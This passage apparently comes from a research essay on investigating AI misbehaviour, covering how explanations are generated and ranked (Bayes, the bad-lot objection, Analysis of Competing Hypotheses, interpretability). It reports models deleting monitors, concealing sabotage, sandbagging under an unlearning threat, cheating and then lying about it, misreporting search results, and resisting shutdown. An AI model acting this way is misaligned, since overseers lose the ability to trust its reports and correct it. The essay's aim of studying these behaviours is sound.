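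Specific questions give clearer answers, but researchers first have to think of the options. After 70 runs in which the model had warned investors, the researchers asked whether it had wanted to protect the investor or hold the company accountable, and it chose protection every time. They already had this idea from an earlier experiment that changed the recipient of the email. In that experiment, the model gave warnings in 88% of runs when writing to the board and 11% when writing to landlords.

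Asking a model the same question in two ways can produce a new explanation. After cheating in the guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking called its method legitimate about 80% of the time. When the researchers described the same conduct in the third person, it never called the method legitimate. The mismatch suggests that the model was rationalizing, which neither answer alone would have suggested.

Training may improve a model's answers about its own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behavior, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not trained on. Training them to explain their behavior in their own words gave mixed results, but hypothesis generation depends on this ability, since only an open-ended answer can name a cause that the questioner hasn't considered.

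*If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes this point with a thought experiment. Some researchers think it is acceptable for a chain of thought to become hard to read, as long as a monitor can still use it to predict the properties of the agent's behavior that people care about. Suppose such a monitor answered every yes-or-no question correctly. The operator asks whether the agent was trying to reduce latency, then whether it was trying to escape, and the answer to both is no. The operator now has no other explanation to ask about. If the operator had a list of about a million candidates that included the true one, 20 well-chosen questions could identify it ($2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$), but the monitor doesn't supply the list.

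The argument is a good reason not to rely on real monitors alone, because they look for properties that someone has specified, such as deception or sabotage. Taken literally, though, it goes too far. With an oracle that could answer any question, someone could work out the explanation by asking about its letters one at a time, starting with whether the first falls between A and M.

### Training history

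Developers can also compare a model before and after a stage of training. If the earlier version never deletes monitors and the later one does, something in that stage probably contributed. Rare behaviors are harder to compare this way, because a few thousand runs of each version may not produce them at all.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way around this. Goodfire, an interpretability company, works with logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The method exaggerates whatever training changed:

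$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

Here $\ell$ denotes the logits, and the positive number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the amplification. Goodfire trained a small model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. Amplification raised the rate of harmful replies from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. The method can therefore reveal behaviors that nobody thought to look for. It doesn't explain them or show how common they are, since it is designed to inflate their frequency.

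Tracing a behavior to particular training examples comes closer to an explanation. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated why OLMo 2 7B became much more likely to fulfill harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The change appeared while the model was being trained on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, and ranked the training pairs by how closely they matched that difference.

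In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, which suggested that many labels were reversed. Removing the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behavior by 63%. Swapping their labels reduced it by 78%.

The researchers had to know which behavior they were tracing to build this ranking. They also tried grouping prompts and training pairs without naming a behavior first, and found a cluster of harmful compliance. They do not claim that this method alone would have rediscovered the formatting effect. Training data explains why a model has a tendency, but it may not explain how the model understood a particular situation. If an agent deleted monitors because its training rewarded fast code, an investigator would still need to ask whether it knew that the operator wanted a particular monitor kept.

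### Catalogues of known failures

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten benign explanations that can serve as a checklist. Several involve a model misreading its situation. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated a test environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. Other Gemini models recognized that a test was looking for a particular bad action and deliberately took it. An investigator who knew these cases would have a third candidate explanation for the deleted monitor, that the agent thought it was in an exercise and that removing the monitor was part of the solution.

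A catalogue contains only explanations that someone has already found, and this one contains only benign ones, because it was meant to show how often alarming behavior has a benign explanation. An investigator who used nothing else would have no misaligned motives among the candidate explanations. The cases also come from particular models, and a new model may fail in ways that those models did not.

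### The bad lot objection

Even an investigator who uses all of these sources may miss the truth. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built an objection to inference to the best explanation on this possibility in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it in roughly these steps:

1. The inference selects the best of the explanations that people have considered.
2. It is reliable only if the best explanation of all is usually among them.
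3. People have hardly ever considered every potential explanation, and it is implausible that they have a special gift for thinking of the right one.
4. So the fact that an explanation beats the others on the list does not justify believing it. It may be "the best of a bad lot".

One reply is to add a final hypothesis, "none of the above", so that the list must contain the truth. But such a hypothesis makes no definite predictions. Suppose that the operator gives latency a probability of 0.60, escape 0.15 and "none of the above" 0.25. The agent then deletes a monitor that adds no delay, which it would do in 5% of runs if it were cutting latency and 60% if it were escaping. Let $L$ be the unknown probability of the deletion if neither explanation is true. The probability of escape becomes

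$$\frac{0.15\times0.60}{0.60\times0.05+0.15\times0.60+0.25L}=\frac{0.09}{0.12+0.25L}$$

which is 75% if $L=0$ and only 24% if $L=1$. Escape is three times as probable as latency in either case, but the operator can't tell whether it is probable overall. The extra hypothesis makes the ignorance visible without reducing it.

Other replies change the rule. Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton would accept the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory or good enough, though the Encyclopedia points out that we still have no criterion for this. Theo Kuipers would conclude only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. That is easier to defend but may not be enough to choose a fix, since a fix based on the less mistaken of two wrong explanations can still fail.

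Some philosophers reject the objection. Lipton argued that if scientists can rank theories reliably, they must also tend to think of true ones, because reliable ranking depends on true background theories that scientists must have thought of at some point. Jonah Schupbach replied that a poor set of candidate explanations is not a flaw in the inference itself, just as a false premise does not make a deduction invalid. Dellsén (2017), in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, argues that these replies do not undermine the objection. The replies seem especially weak for AI oversight. Investigators have little established theory of model motives to use in ranking explanations, and knowing that the form of an inference is sound does not help an operator whose list of explanations is incomplete.

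Davey (2024) offers a more practical reply in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations of Inference to the Best Explanation*. On Davey's version of the rule, people may infer the best explanation only once they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so the inference comes late in an inquiry. For a model incident, these explanations would presumably include any that investigators could find by reading many transcripts, asking the training team and checking past cases. An operator who had compared only latency and escape would not yet be entitled to infer either.

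The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from history for a similar worry, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives in 2006. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that later scientists accepted, and Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably failing in the same way. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes the problem as combining two older challenges to science, that evidence can fail to settle which theory is true and that theories people once believed turned out to be false. Stanford goes further than van Fraassen, who says that we lack a reason to think the truth is among the explanations being considered, by offering evidence that it often isn't. Critics reply that the earlier failures arose from particular historical circumstances and may not carry over to the present.

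The ten alarming behaviors look like a small version of Stanford's record, since in each case a less obvious explanation replaced the alarming one. But Stanford was concerned with fundamental scientific theories, and an explanation like "the model thought this was a puzzle" doesn't require a new one. It is encouraging that investigators found these explanations with ordinary methods, but such a list can't include the incidents that everyone still explains wrongly.

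### Claude Opus 4.5 and the search results

The Claude Opus 4.5 incident happened during an automated audit of an early version of the model. According to Anthropic, the auditing agent invented news reports that the company had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal and returned them as search results. According to the instructions, the user would not see the raw results. Claude ignored the reports and told the user that interpretability research was progressing well, as if its search had found this.

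The visible response gives no reason for the omission, so someone who had only the transcript might suspect that Claude was protecting its developer's reputation, disbelieved the reports, or recognized a test. Anthropic thought the most likely cause was Claude's training against prompt injection. If Claude took the reports for a prompt injection, it was partly right, since the auditor had planted them.

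People who knew what the training contained were the most likely to have listed this hypothesis in advance. An outside investigator could have got it from a catalogue only after someone had recorded a similar case. Anthropic later found that Claude models that refused to help with some safety research may have treated the requests as attempts to get around their safeguards. Anyone who remembered the search case would have thought of that explanation quickly.

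Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to look for support inside the model. Features that researchers had labeled as relating to prompt injection were active, but so was one labeled "holding back one's true thoughts". Anthropic also had the model continue the transcript as if it were a document analyzing the assistant's conduct. Most of these analyses approved of resisting a possible attack, but 12 of 30 mentioned that the response could count as uncooperative or deceptive.

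The prompt-injection hypothesis better explains why Claude ignored the reports than why it presented its own knowledge as search results. A model could ignore an attack and still tell the user that the search had returned something suspicious. Anthropic's training account may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the model was unaware of misleading anyone.

### DeepSeek R1 and its earlier self

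In the sabotaged evaluation, DeepSeek R1 found a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of itself, saying that the copy had replaced difficult math questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. A form then asked R1 whether it had seen anything suspicious, and Aditya and Gerson counted the answer "no" as deception.

R1 might have opposed the weapons, or it might not have realized that the form covered the note. The researchers tested the second possibility by changing the note to say that the earlier copy had tampered for fun. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood the question.

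The less obvious explanation came from reading R1's chain of thought. R1 repeatedly reasoned that it was the same model that had written the note and should therefore act consistently with it. In one run it wrote, "We are the same model and share the same ethical stance?" This led the researchers to attribute the sabotage to a whistleblowing developer instead, which cut R1's deception to about a sixth of its original rate. Other models' deception fell by half at most.

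Investigators might not have guessed in advance that a model would treat the earlier copy's decision as evidence of its own values. Loyalty to the earlier copy is a much more obvious explanation, and Aditya and Gerson include it among the possible motives. Experience with other models would have helped little, because their reasoning contained statements of this kind less often. The training team might not have known either, unless they had seen R1 reason this way before.

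Further experiments supported the explanation but did not make it precise. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier copy from R1's reasoning and let it continue, deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. Deception also fell when they deleted the note's closing appeal, "I hope you understand why I did this." R1 may have inferred its values from the note, or any reminder of the earlier copy may have been enough to push it toward concealment. They leave this open, so the hypothesis they found by reading R1's reasoning still covers several candidate explanations.

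## How are competing explanations ranked?

Suppose the operator sorts the explanations for the deleted monitor into three mutually exclusive groups. "Mistake," as defined earlier, applies if the agent saw only slow code. "Subversion" means that the agent deleted the monitor to escape oversight. "Anything else" covers every other explanation, including those nobody has thought of. In this example, with invented numbers, the operator initially gives mistake a probability of 0.90, subversion 0.02 and anything else 0.08.

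Then the operator notices that the agent's commit message, its written summary of the changes, leaves out the deletion. The operator estimates the probability of this omission at 0.05 if the deletion was a mistake, 0.6 if it was subversion and 0.1 otherwise. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{subversion}\mid\text{omission})=\frac{0.02\times0.6}{0.90\times0.05+0.02\times0.6+0.08\times0.1}=\frac{0.012}{0.065}\approx0.18$$

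Next, the operator reruns the task with code that is just as slow but has no monitoring role, and the deletions stop. The operator estimates the probability of this result as 0.1 if the deletions were a mistake, 0.8 if they were subversion, and 0.2 if they had any other explanation. Multiplying the terms above by these values and renormalizing raises the probability of subversion to $0.0096/0.0157$, or about 61%.

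| Explanation | At the outset | After the omission | After the omission and the rerun | The same, if "anything else" predicts both facts as well as subversion does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 90% | 69% | 29% | 9% |
| Subversion | 2% | 18% | 61% | 18% |
| Anything else | 8% | 12% | 10% | 73% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the figures for "anything else", which the operator had little basis for choosing. Perhaps the agent thought it was in a hacking exercise and had to defeat the monitor. Such an agent might also keep quiet about the deletion and ignore code that monitors nothing. If explanations like this made up the whole 8%, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.8, subversion would end near 18% and "anything else" near 73%. This illustrates the bad lot objection, since an operator who had compared only mistake and subversion would have put subversion at 68%.

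Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the two facts are independent given each explanation. If the operator already knew that the deletion was a mistake, learning about the commit message should not change how probable the rerun's result is. This can easily fail. Suppose the agent followed an old instruction in the repository to remove outdated monitoring code without comment. That would explain both why the commit message didn't mention the deletion and why the agent showed no interest in slow code that monitors nothing. If, among mistakes where the commit message didn't mention the deletion, the rerun came out this way half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the final probabilities would be 67% for mistake and 28% for subversion.

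The starting probabilities matter too. If subversion starts at 0.002 instead of 0.02, and the difference is added to mistake, the final probability of subversion is only 13%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that reasonable observers would start out skeptical, so it would take a large body of evidence to convince them of a true case. One reason is the record of benign explanations discussed earlier. The other is that sensational claims about AI have made true cases less credible. That is a reason to distrust headlines, but it has little bearing on an operator who has the logs.

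An explanation doesn't have to rank first to deserve a response. Suppose a subversive agent would do twenty times as much harm as the burden of extra defenses, and the defenses would prevent that harm. They are then worth having whenever subversion is more than 5% probable. The omission alone would be enough evidence for the operator to reach that threshold. The post lists responses much less drastic than withdrawing a model, such as accepting a less useful but more closely controlled agent, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power.

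### Evidence that separates the explanations

The omission and the rerun change the ranking because they are 12 and 8 times as probable under subversion as under mistake. Other evidence looks suggestive but favors neither explanation. For example, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that a software project's maintainer was an AI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human maintainer who uses such assistants would explain the file equally well.

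The rate at which a model misbehaves in a single scenario often fits more than one explanation. If a model frequently resists shutdown in a scenario researchers built, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that a similar one could have pushed the model into almost anything. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) recommend instead measuring how the rate changes, for example when researchers add or remove the threat to the model.

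A model that resists shutdown less often than other models may care less about surviving, or it may just be less willing to interfere with procedures that humans have set up. These explanations predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown procedure. To measure self-preservation more directly, researchers could compare how often the model interferes when interfering would change the outcome and when it would not.

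Changes to a scenario can also mislead researchers who have already adjusted it to get a result. Suppose a scenario threatens a model with replacement, and researchers keep rewording it until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat and the misbehavior declines, that doesn't show the threat was the cause. They had selected wording that happened to work with the threat in place, so almost any further change would probably have lowered the rate. Järviniemi, Makins and their coauthors call this circular analysis. They tried to limit it by testing each rewording on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models, rather than tuning one version that they expected to produce misbehavior.

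Incident investigators examine a deletion only after it has happened, so they can't tell from the incident alone how common the behavior is. Suppose an agent deletes slow code in 2% of runs, whatever the code does. If the operator edits what the code does but leaves it slow, 100 reruns would still include no deletions about 13% of the time ($0.98^{100}\approx0.13$). Before concluding that an edit stopped the behavior, the operator needs to rerun the original version to find out how often the behavior occurred.

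### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

Researchers ranked explanations by their predictions when they studied a coding shortcut that Kimi K2 Thinking took in 13% of runs. The model violated the prompt by getting its commit through without fixing the type errors (places where the code uses the wrong kind of data) that had blocked it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sets out simple versions of the experiments:

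| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laziness: the model was avoiding effort | The shortcut becomes steadily less common as the number of errors falls | It did |
| Error: the model thought it should leave the errors alone | When asked about the situation in the third person, the model sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Knowing violation: the model knew that the developer would disapprove | The model chooses a review too narrow to expose the shortcut more often after taking it than after honest work | The researchers never saw this |

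The steady decline is good evidence for laziness, but another explanation also fits. A conscientious engineer asked to commit one file might fix three old errors but decide that fixing hundreds goes beyond the request. The third-person answers count against this explanation, since a model that held that view should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone. The two experiments together support the laziness explanation better than either does alone.

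The shortcut could be both lazy and a knowing violation, so the researchers first asked whether it was intentional, then whether the model knew it was unwelcome. The model's reasoning included rationalizations like "My approach is more proper than the user's". This suggests that the model knew it was departing from the request, but it may have believed the user would be pleased, as people sometimes do when they depart from a request.

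The missing cover-up would be strong evidence of innocence only if a guilty model would probably have covered up. Let $d$ be the probability that the review test would have exposed a model that knew its shortcut was unwelcome, and suppose that the test never incriminates an innocent model. If knowing violation starts at 50%, then a clean result reduces it to

$$\frac{0.5(1-d)}{0.5(1-d)+0.5}=\frac{1-d}{2-d}$$

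which is 9% if $d=0.9$ and 44% if $d=0.2$. The possibilities mentioned earlier, such as the model suspecting a test or misunderstanding the review options, are all reasons to think that $d$ might be low. *Model Incrimination* accordingly describes its case here as one built on absence of evidence, with confounds that limit confidence in it.

To help estimate $d$, researchers could run a positive control by giving the same choice of reviews to a model they had instructed to hide its shortcuts. If that model rarely chose the narrow review, the clean result for Kimi K2 Thinking would be weak evidence. If it usually chose that review, the options were at least understandable, although Kimi K2 Thinking might still have been unwilling to hide anything.

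The model's behavior in the number-guessing game makes general unwillingness less plausible, because it shows that the model sometimes conceals a shortcut, at least when honesty carries an explicit penalty. After the model had cheated, researchers told it that they had no logs and would disqualify models with illegitimate solutions, then asked how it had found the number. In 4 of 20 runs, it falsely claimed to have used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers.

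### Kimi K2.5 and the fundraising email

Several explanations of Kimi K2.5's warnings to investors can be true at once. The model might warn investors partly because the surveillance is wrong and partly because the investors could lose money. Dividing 100% of probability among such explanations makes little sense, so the researchers instead ranked them by how much the warnings declined when they removed each one's apparent cause.

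Ethical concern ranked first by a wide margin, as the edit that tested it reduced warnings from 65% of runs to 35%. Telling the model that investors faced no risk reduced warnings only to 54%, and adding an assessment that the company's operations were lawful reduced them to about 56%. Warnings fell to about 3% only when the researchers combined several edits.

Two of the smaller causes show why testing edits one at a time can fail. One was the company's location in Myanmar. The other was a sentence in its files saying that investor materials described the surveillance client vaguely as "regional security services". The researchers tested both after removing the ethical and legal triggers, and the model warned investors in these shares of runs:

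| | Sentence kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Company in Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the sentence had no noticeable effect on its own, and moving the company lowered the rate by five percentage points. If these effects added up, making both changes would have left the rate at about 14%, but it fell to 3%. Either cue alone was probably enough to sustain most of the remaining warnings to investors.

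Single edits can also overstate a cause. If a model acts only when two reasons are both present, removing either one stops the behavior, so each looks like the whole explanation. The 30-point drop from removing the ethical content therefore measures what that content contributed while the other triggers were present, not a fixed share of the 65%.

Percentage points can also make equal effects look unequal, because a rate of 3% can fall by at most three points. Järviniemi, Makins and their coauthors prefer to compare odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from 33% to 50% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 1% to 2%. Moving the company to Sweden divided the odds of a warning by about 1.3 in the original task, where the rate fell from 65% to 59%, and by almost 8 when the other triggers were gone. The second figure is rough,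 since a rate of 3% rests on very few warnings, but the gap between the two is too large to be explained by the use of percentage points.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Six possible causes, each present or absent, already give 64 versions of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues studied 12 factors, some with as many as eight settings, which allow more than seven million combinations. They set each factor at random, independently of the others, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. They then fitted a logistic regression, in which

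$$\text{odds of unsanctioned behavior}=\exp\big(b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12})\big)$$

Here $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the settings of the factors, each $c_i$ is the estimated effect of one factor, and $b$ is the baseline for a given model and environment. This measures each factor against many backgrounds, so its estimated effect does not depend on one arbitrary version of the task.

But the equation has no term for two factors acting together. The company's location, for example, matters much more once other reasons are gone, so the equation would give it a moderate average effect that describes neither situation well. Investigators who suspect that one cause is substituting for another need to add such a term or remove both causes together, as the researchers did here.

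### Simplicity, scope and agreement between methods

Philosophers have proposed several qualities, often called explanatory virtues, that make one explanation better than another. Simplicity is the most familiar. One version is the Bayesian point made earlier, that adding a claim to a hypothesis can never make it more probable. Another version favors hypotheses that are compatible with fewer possible results. The hypothesis "The agent is subversive but behaves well when it suspects a test" fits a rerun whether the deletions stop or continue. If it gives each result a probability of 0.5, and a more definite hypothesis gave 0.9 to the result that occurred, the odds shift toward the definite hypothesis by a factor of 1.8. The flexible hypothesis can still be true, but each result that fits it supports it less because its probability is divided among more possible results.

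Neither argument is a reason to prefer explanations with a single cause. Someone who preferred one motive to several would have attributed all of Kimi K2.5's runs to ethical concern and been wrong about 35% of them. Language models learn from a wide variety of text over several stages of training, so there is little reason to expect one motive behind each action.

Scope, the range of facts that an explanation covers, did more to improve the account of Kimi K2.5. Ethical concern explains why the model sent fewer warnings when the surveillance content was removed, but not why the warning rate depended so heavily on who would receive the email. The surveillance was equally wrong whoever the recipient was, yet the model warned the board most often, a potential acquirer in 56% of runs, a reporter in 29% and a regulator in 23%. If the main motive were to hold the company accountable for the surveillance,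 the reporter and the regulator should have ranked near the top. A motive to protect the recipient explains this order better, but it doesn't explain why the warning rate fell only to 54% when investors faced no financial risk. Both sets of results fit the explanation that the model tends to disclose serious wrongdoing to people who are about to make a decision without knowing about it. This explanation is less simple than either motive alone, but it ranks higher because it fits more of the evidence.

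Covering many cases counts in an explanation's favor only if its predictions come true. "The model will do anything to win" would explain many kinds of behavior, and it seems to fit how Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved on puzzles. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the model often cheated egregiously, and instructions did little to stop it. But most of the cheating disappeared when the researchers had the model play against a human. A better explanation would have to account for that exception.

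Scope also helps when single transcripts are too ambiguous to rank explanations. A model that reports success on unfinished work may be trying to look successful, or it may be unable to tell that the work is unfinished. The post suggests checking across many runs whether the behavior varies with task difficulty, oversight and what the model stands to gain. If false reports became rarer under close oversight and the work was no easier, inability alone would be a poor explanation.

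*Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent methods, but different methods can still share a flaw. After Kimi K2.5 had warned investors, researchers asked it to rank five motives, once as its own and once as those of a model whose transcript it was reading. Both times it ranked human rights first and legal compliance second. Both rankings came from the same model and the same list of motives, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Ethics also came first in the edits, which matters more because the edits do not rely on the model's opinion of itself.

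Editing a prompt can support or obscure an explanation, as happened with the math test on which DeepSeek R1 seemed to take a warning as an instruction. The warning was that developers would make R1 unlearn its abilities if it scored above 50%, and R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Researchers first added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. Taken alone, this suggests that confusion accounted for less than half of the underperformance. But in its reasoning, R1 often acknowledged the new sentence and then let the warning override it, so the edit had not removed the confusion.

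They then tried two different edits. One marked the warning as a comment for developers and removed a phrase about seeing whether the model could be deployed. The other moved the warning to a list of deleted text, indicating that the user had not meant R1 to see it. With these edits, underperformance fell to 4.2%. Both edits may also have made the warning less prominent, which could reduce underperformance in a model that simply wanted to be deployed. The second edit partly addresses this concern because it made clear that the consequences still applied.

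The post advises investigators to report hedged conclusions, since there will probably always be an observation that doesn't fit. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that much of the research attributing humanlike misalignment to models is overconfident and needs stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on it. A ranking is easier to trust when investigators also publish the findings that count against their favored explanation, because a determined search through prompts and methods can turn up some support for almost any motive.

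### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts also have to rank explanations using incomplete and possibly deceptive evidence. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed a procedure for this called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which he described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to counter the habit of choosing a likely explanation early and then collecting evidence for it.

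The analyst lists the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views, and then lists the evidence, including assumptions and any expected signs that are missing. The hypotheses form the columns of a matrix and the evidence forms the rows. The analyst works across each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, and sets aside items that fit them all. The leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The analyst then identifies the few items the conclusion depends on, reports the rival hypotheses too, and notes what future events would change the ranking.

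A matrix for the deleted monitor might look like this, with the hacking exercise as a third hypothesis:

| Evidence | Mistake | Subversion | Hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the monitor | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Its reasoning mentions slow responses | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Its commit message leaves out the deletion | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
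| It spares equally slow code that monitors nothing | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The matrix shows that the remark about slow responses does not help to choose between these hypotheses, though someone reading the transcript might find it persuasive. It also shows that the operator has no evidence yet that distinguishes subversion from the exercise.

But counting inconsistencies is a crude way to rank explanations. The omission alone would put the mistake explanation last, even though the calculation at the start of this section still gave it 69% at that point. The matrix has no natural place for the fact that mistakes are much more common than subversion. An analyst could add that fact as a row, but it would count as one mark among several, however large the difference.

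David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested Heuer's procedure on intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). One group had recently trained in the procedure and used it, while a control group from the same cohort had no such training and used whatever approach they liked. The analysts estimated how likely a person was to belong to each of several fictional tribes, using statistics that let the researchers calculate the right answers. The group using the procedure was better at judging which information was useful, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. The control group's probabilities were also more coherent, meaning that they came closer to obeying rules such as summing to 100%.

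Both groups also gave different probabilities to the same possibility depending on whether the question split it into parts. This could easily happen in an incident review, where "subversion" may seem more probable once someone divides it into escaping, hiding bad code and avoiding shutdown, even without new evidence.

In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the procedure or not, then examined their written work to see how they used it. The trained analysts did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The 2018 and 2019 papers appear to describe the same analysts and task, so they should probably count as one trial.

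The task also gave analysts all the hypotheses and the relevant statistics, so it could not test whether Heuer's procedure helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss, which may be its most valuable contribution to a model investigation. For ranking, the trial gives more support to a statistical correction than to Heuer's procedure. When Mandel and his coauthors adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%.

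Overseers could rank explanations for an incident by averaging the probabilities that several investigators assign to them. The investigators would write down their probabilities separately, and someone would correct any set that didn't sum to one before the team took the average. Averaging reduces errors that differ from one investigator to the next, but not errors they share, such as trusting the same misleading line in the agent's chain of thought.

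## Do interpretability tools explain behavior or only suggest explanations?

If investigators have all trusted the same misleading line in a chain of thought, they might discover their mistake by looking inside the model, where the evidence does not depend on what the model wrote. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and validating the proposal. The second step is abduction, and how much an overseer can conclude from it depends on the validation, which differs greatly from one tool to another.

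### Labels for neurons and features

A neuron is one unit of the network, and its activation is a number that changes from token to token. To label a neuron, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly. A person or a language model then proposes a description of what the passages have in common. To score the description, a model uses it to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on new passages, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

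OpenAI researchers automated this procedure in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, as Šekrst and Geld recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Each neuron is commonly thought to take part in many overlapping features, so researchers moved to sparse autoencoders and labeled their features the same way. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, write a new description for each activation instead of relying on a fixed list of features.

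The OpenAI researchers pointed out that a high score doesn't show whether a label describes what a neuron does or only something that usually accompanies it. Labels for sparse autoencoder features have the same problem. Suppose a feature responds to the word "log", and the test passages containing that word are exactly the ones about monitoring code. The labels "monitoring code" and "the word 'log'" then predict the same activations and get the same score. To separate them, researchers would need passages about monitoring code that don't use the word, and passages about something else, such as firewood, that do. Until someone runs that test, an overseer who sees the "monitoring code" feature activate before a deletion can't tell whether it responded to monitoring code or only to the word "log".

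### Testing a circuit by changing it

Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others, and found that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model first works out the state and then its capital. But the model might instead have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin, with the "Texas" feature active but not affecting the answer.

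The researchers then suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing a feature that played no part in producing the answer would not have had this effect. The test resembles a counterfactual edit, except that the researchers changed the model's internal state instead of its prompt.

Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard for checking an explanation, but they caution that the features belong to a substitute network. Researchers trained the substitute to imitate the original, and it may reach the same outputs by different steps. The substitute's mistakes would tend to show up, though, because the researchers measure the effect of the change in the original model's answer. The larger obstacle is that each prompt takes a great deal of human effort to analyze.

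### Tracing misaligned answers to features

To find out why a model gives bad answers, researchers must choose which features to test. OpenAI's sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features, far too many to test one by one. In earlier work, the company compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning (additional training) and selected the features whose activations differed most. It then tested those features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes.

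Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe two problems with this method. It needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Also, the features that changed most may not cause the behavior, so the selection may leave out the important features before steering begins.

Their replacement, attribution, estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. Let $L$ be the model's loss on that answer, which rises as the answer becomes less probable. For a feature with direction $d$, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

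$$\delta=-(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

where $a$ is the activation at that token, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which $L$ changes as the activation changes. The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is from its usual level.

For example, suppose that $g\cdot d=-0.2$ and the feature is 3 units above its average. Then $\delta=0.6$, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. If $L$ is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, the answer would become about 55% as probable as before ($e^{-0.6}\approx0.55$). A feature that is just as active but doesn't affect the answer scores zero, whereas a comparison of activations might have ranked it near the top. The estimate can be poor if the gradient changes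 substantially as the feature returns to its average.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that then misbehaved much more broadly. They call its harmful answers "misaligned" without examining whether the model represented them as unwelcome. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and selected the 100 features whose attribution differed most between the two kinds of answer. In a second study, they used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

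Steering supported the selection in both studies. Weakening many of these features made the misbehaving model behave better, and strengthening many of them made a well-behaved model behave worse. Features chosen by attribution had these effects more often than features chosen by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it produced a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation. GPT-5 labeled the passages that activated the feature most as long-form political argumentation, and labeled the model's output under steering as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. Someone who had only the first label would have had little reason to suspect that the feature affected either behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature, partly because of the steering results.

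The steering shows that the feature can push a model toward both kinds of answer, but what the feature represents is less clear. It might represent something like hostility or an overheated style that makes harmful answers more likely, since either would fit the results.

### When several circuits fit

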